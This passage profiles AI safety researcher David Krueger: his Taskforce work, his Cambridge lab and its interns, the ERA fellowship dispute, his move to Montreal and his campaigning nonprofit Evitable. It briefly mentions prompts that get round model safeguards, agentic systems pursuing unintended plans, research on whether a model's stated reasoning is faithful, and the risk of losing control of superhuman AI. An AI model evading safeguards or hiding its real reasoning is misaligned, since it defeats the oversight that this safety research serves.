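Krueger had wanted an academic job partly so that he could speak out, and in 2023 he did so more publicly than before. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several leading AI companies. Krueger says he initiated the statement, and Evitable, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, repeats this in an appeal to donors. Neither account is independent, and neither makes clear whether he had the idea, wrote the text or recruited the signatories. But the statement fits his view that researchers kept quiet about extinction because they feared for their careers, since a long list of eminent signatories was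 an obvious way to ease that fear.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce

That autumn he joined the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, a new unit for evaluating the dangers of the most advanced AI models, so that companies would not be the only judges of their own products. In its first progress report, the Taskforce aimed to give its researchers the resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, which had agreed to provide deep access to their models (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Krueger had never found a good answer to the objection that academics lack such access. The Taskforce offered an alternative to universities and companies, at least for people who could work inside government.

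Sources differ on Krueger's title at the Taskforce. In September 2023 the Taskforce announced only that he would work with it as it scoped its research programme before an AI safety summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November. It gave the title of research director to Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine learning professor. In the University of Cambridge's interview *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), published on the summit's first day, Krueger called himself a research director. The same title appears in the acknowledgements of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which he wrote with Bengio, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others. He may have received it after the September announcement.

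The sources also differ on the dates. Krueger's CV lists the post as lasting from September to December 2023, but Ian Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, credited him with six months of help and reported in February that he was returning to academia and advocacy. Hogarth, who chaired both the Taskforce and the institute that replaced it, may have counted informal work before or after the post.

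Krueger was helping to build a testing programme, but in the Cambridge interview he was cautious about how much evaluations can establish and warned regulators not to rely on testing too heavily. A new way of prompting a model may bring out dangerous abilities that testers missed, or get round its safeguards. Further training, or a connection to other tools, may change how the model behaves after the test. He thought open-ended testing by people could sometimes reveal more than a technical method, but called the science immature. He said researchers knew that simple metrics were not enough for large language models but did not know what to use instead. He also wanted to find problems that have no technical solution and bring them to regulators' attention.

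It is unclear how the job affected his group. He had seven doctoral students at the start of 2023, and none of them seems to have published an account of that autumn. Gal kept his Oxford position, and the Taskforce described Krueger as still leading his Cambridge group, so Krueger was probably dividing his time. Work continued on at least one large project, the survey of research questions that Usman Anwar coordinated, which came out in April 2024. Students who chose their own topics could also probably manage a few months of reduced supervision more easily than students who depended on his direction.

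### A name and an internship

Soon after the Taskforce job ended, the group was recruiting as the Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL). The earliest known use of the name is in a LessWrong notice inviting applications for a paid research internship, due by 29 January 2024. The group appears simply as "a research group" in the Cambridge interview from November and as "my research group" on Krueger's University of Cambridge profile. That is weak evidence that the name was new, because universities often describe a professor's group this way and he may never have updated the profile. The name does not seem to have marked a change in the group's status, since it remained part of the Department of Engineering.

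The internship covered technical and governance research, and interns could work remotely. The lab planned to notify shortlisted candidates by 16 February, less than three weeks after the deadline. Internships let the small group try out more people than it could take on as doctoral students, and remote interns didn't need visas or desks.

The ERA Fellowship's list of fellows for summer 2024 includes three KASL interns, who probably came through this notice. Karim Abdel Sadek, a master's student in Amsterdam, worked on goal misgeneralisation. Itamar Pres, an undergraduate at the University of Michigan, and Joschka Braun, a master's student at Tübingen, worked on activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. Pres was trying to steer several behaviours at once, and Braun was studying the method's limitations. None of the three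 was a Cambridge student, and all did technical projects. It is not known whether the lab found anyone for governance work.

### The lab's neighbours

KASL's oldest documented tie in Cambridge was with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Krueger became an affiliate in February 2022. CSER's profile of Krueger features a paper on the harms of increasingly agentic algorithmic systems. Its 22 authors included his students Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Lauro Langosco, and Alan Chan, a doctoral student at Mila. The paper identifies four characteristics that tend to make a system more autonomous and better able to carry out plans its designers never intended.

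Nitarshan Rajkumar, another author, had paused his doctorate in April 2023 to join the government department that housed the Taskforce. He was its only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June, and the two did the Taskforce's early hiring. That connection may help explain how Krueger came to work there.

The lab's links with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge centre for research on AI, are harder to trace. Both were partners of the ERA fellowship, a summer programme for people early in their careers. ERA worked from Meridian, an office in central Cambridge that it shared with several independent projects and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which runs courses and research programmes. The lab's only known connection with the hub is through ERA.

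ERA had closer ties to KASL than the hub did. Langosco was one of its mentors in 2023 and Anwar in 2024. Another 2024 mentor, Fazl Barez, was a research fellow at Oxford with affiliations at both KASL and CSER, according to the ERA Fellowship. Fellows in 2024 spent eight weeks in Cambridge and received about £5,250, equivalent to a salary of £34,125 a year, plus free accommodation. The programme gave the lab's interns a paid summer in the city and its doctoral students practice in supervising.

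The lab also played a small part in an argument about ERA's purpose. For 2024 ERA restricted its fellowship to AI safety and governance, although its name had once stood for Existential Risks Alliance and earlier fellows had also studied biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war. When a former research manager asked why, ERA replied that Cambridge had exceptional AI talent, that ERA had formed close partnerships with CFI and KASL, and that the Meridian office was an ideal place to find mentors. But it gave more weight to the success of its former fellows. Four of the six alumni stories it had chosen to highlight were about people who went on to work on AI safety.

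The research manager, who had run ERA's AI governance work, was not persuaded, arguing that CFI and the office had been there for years and so could not explain a change in 2024. By the same reasoning, ERA could have kept its wider remit because CSER was nearby. The manager also thought the comparison between alumni was unfair, because there had been more AI fellows, they had been more senior, and many more jobs had opened up in AI in the previous year than in nuclear or climate risk.

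A former climate fellow and research manager added that there had been only seven climate fellows, five of them from the previous summer, and that perhaps three of those five had been free to look for work for more than three months. The same critic said that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one of the other subjects had since found jobs or doctoral places connected with existential risk from AI. If that is right, the broader programme was already bringing people into AI safety. The critic also thought that Cambridge's real advantage was that people working on different risks met there, and that London might suit a programme devoted to AI better.

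Both critics accepted that junior people could find work more easily in AI. The climate manager thought this probably favoured the change on balance, but added that many of the AI fellows might have entered the field anyway, whereas ERA might have changed the direction of a fellow who arrived with little interest in existential risk. Adam Gleave had made a similar distinction when he assessed Krueger's group for the Long-Term Future Fund.

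ERA's argument about local talent also seems weak given its own list of mentors. Only three of the 16 mentors for 2024 had a Cambridge post or affiliation in their descriptions: Anwar, Barez and Lorenzo Pacchiardi of CFI. The others worked elsewhere, many of them in the United States. KASL did supply mentors and fellows, but ERA could evidently recruit mentors from elsewhere. The partnership was also brief. The 2024 fellowship ended on 23 August, and Krueger's time at Cambridge ended the next month. By August 2025 ERA listed CFI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as its partners, and no longer listed KASL.

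### The move to Montreal

According to his CV, Krueger's job at Cambridge ended in September 2024 and his post at the Université de Montréal began that November. He had been at Cambridge for a little over three years. There is no known public explanation for the move. Montreal had its attractions, since he had trained at Mila and Bengio was now working on AI safety too, but there is no evidence that he moved for these reasons.

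Mila's *David Scott Krueger* profile lists him as an assistant professor in the university's computer science department, the same rank he had held at Cambridge. He also kept his CSER affiliation. The name KASL does not appear in the Mila profile or in CIFAR's profile of him.

The Canadian post brought a different kind of funding. In 2025 CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, appointed Krueger to a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The chairs are part of Canada's national AI strategy and give professors stable funding for research and training new researchers, according to Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. The value of his chair is not public. CIFAR receives money from the governments of Canada, Alberta and Quebec and from private donors, whereas his Cambridge grants had all been private. The programme exists partly to recruit researchers to Canada,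 so the prospect of a chair may have helped attract him. He also holds a professorship in responsible AI from IVADO, a Quebec AI research consortium. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, lists him in its programme on the science of trustworthy AI.

He left at an awkward time for some of his students. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so a student who started with him in 2021 would have been close to finishing, but one who started in 2022 might have had two years left. There is no record of what happened to most of his students.

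The exception is Krasheninnikov, who describes himself as a Cambridge doctoral student working with Krueger and Richard Turner. Turner was still in Cambridge, and a student with a second supervisor there could continue without moving or starting again after Krueger left. Besides their paper with Turner on how language models encode the order of their training, Krasheninnikov and Krueger co-wrote a 2025 paper with five others on detecting high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity. It won an award at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Krasheninnikov's case doesn't show how the others managed, particularly any without a second supervisor.

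### From research to campaigning

Krueger joined the board of the nonprofit Center for AI Policy in 2024. In 2025 he founded his own nonprofit, Evitable, which campaigns to stop the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and is not accepting new students.

He set out his reasoning in *AI is not inevitable*, the post that launched the organisation. He argued that losing control of superhuman AI is a large risk, though not a certainty, and not worth taking if there is any tolerable way to avoid it. He thought governments could avoid it by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and verifying that everyone complied. This seemed feasible to him because building ever larger AI systems depends on a few concentrated supply chains, enormous investment and government support.

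Krueger compared the plan to the control of nuclear weapons. He conceded that nuclear capabilities had still spread gradually, but thought governments would find more political will to prevent a weapon that nobody had yet built. The comparison helps his case less than he suggests, because a danger that does not yet exist, though easier to prevent, is also easier to doubt, and governments would have to give up chips that are already useful and profitable. He thought the barriers were political rather than technical. He admitted that he did not know whether the plan was the best one, but said he had not heard a better one.

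This changed his occupation more than his views, since he had doubted for years that technical work would be enough. Evitable also argues in its appeal that most current AI safety work is unlikely to be enough if alignment turns out to be hard.

On the podcast For Humanity, Krueger argued that there were less than five years left to change course. His 2021 case for academia implies that someone who expects so little time should not take on new doctoral students, because they would graduate too late to help.

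Evitable's early team consisted of Krueger, a publicist, a consultant, an assistant and Krueger's sister Gretchen, a former OpenAI researcher who was volunteering. They planned to spend the first part of 2026 on media appearances and testing messages, then to build coalitions and make AI a prominent issue before the American midterm elections in November. They hoped voters would treat the elections as a referendum on whether frontier AI development should continue.

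In the same appeal they warned that the campaign might divide opinion along party lines or damage the reputations of other people in AI safety. They promised to check facts strictly, avoid politically coded language and seek political balance in hiring and funding. Those precautions are sensible, but the plan makes partisan division hard to avoid, because voters in a midterm election mostly have to choose between two parties.

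Evitable was self-funded at first. Private donors had tentatively promised it $40,000, and it expected support from the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, all of which had helped to fund Krueger's Cambridge group or its students. Some small donors saw the expected reliance on these funders as a reason to give. Josh Thorsteinson argued that many individual donations would show that people cared about the issue and would leave the organisation freer to say what it liked.

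By September 2026, some company leaders had moved closer to Krueger's position. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Krueger welcomed it but thought the plans did not go far or fast enough (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time' if AI slowdown doesn't go far enough*). He wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development, whereas a slowdown would still lead to more powerful systems.

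### Cambridge after Krueger

AI safety work in Cambridge continued without him. In July 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025), by then part of Meridian, advertised for someone to manage its technical programmes. It described a base in central Cambridge with more than 100 researchers, technologists and founders, though that figure includes people working on biosecurity and related subjects. ERA's fellowship also continues, with a ten-week round planned in the city from January 2027.

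Meridian has also taken on research that would once have suited a university lab. Puria Radmard, a Cambridge doctoral student in computational neuroscience, co-leads a research team at Meridian, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*. The team studies whether the reasoning a language model writes before an answer reflects how it reached that answer. The UK AI Security Institute, the successor to the Taskforce where Krueger worked, funds part of the research.

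Krueger's former department is still involved in AI safety. Meridian has run a course on language models and AI agents in one of the department's lecture rooms, and the department has advertised a doctoral place in the safety of large language models. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds the place, but on much tighter terms than it gave Krueger. According to the University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety*, the student must spend the first 18 months on one of two projects already chosen. The student, supervisor and funder then decide together what comes next.
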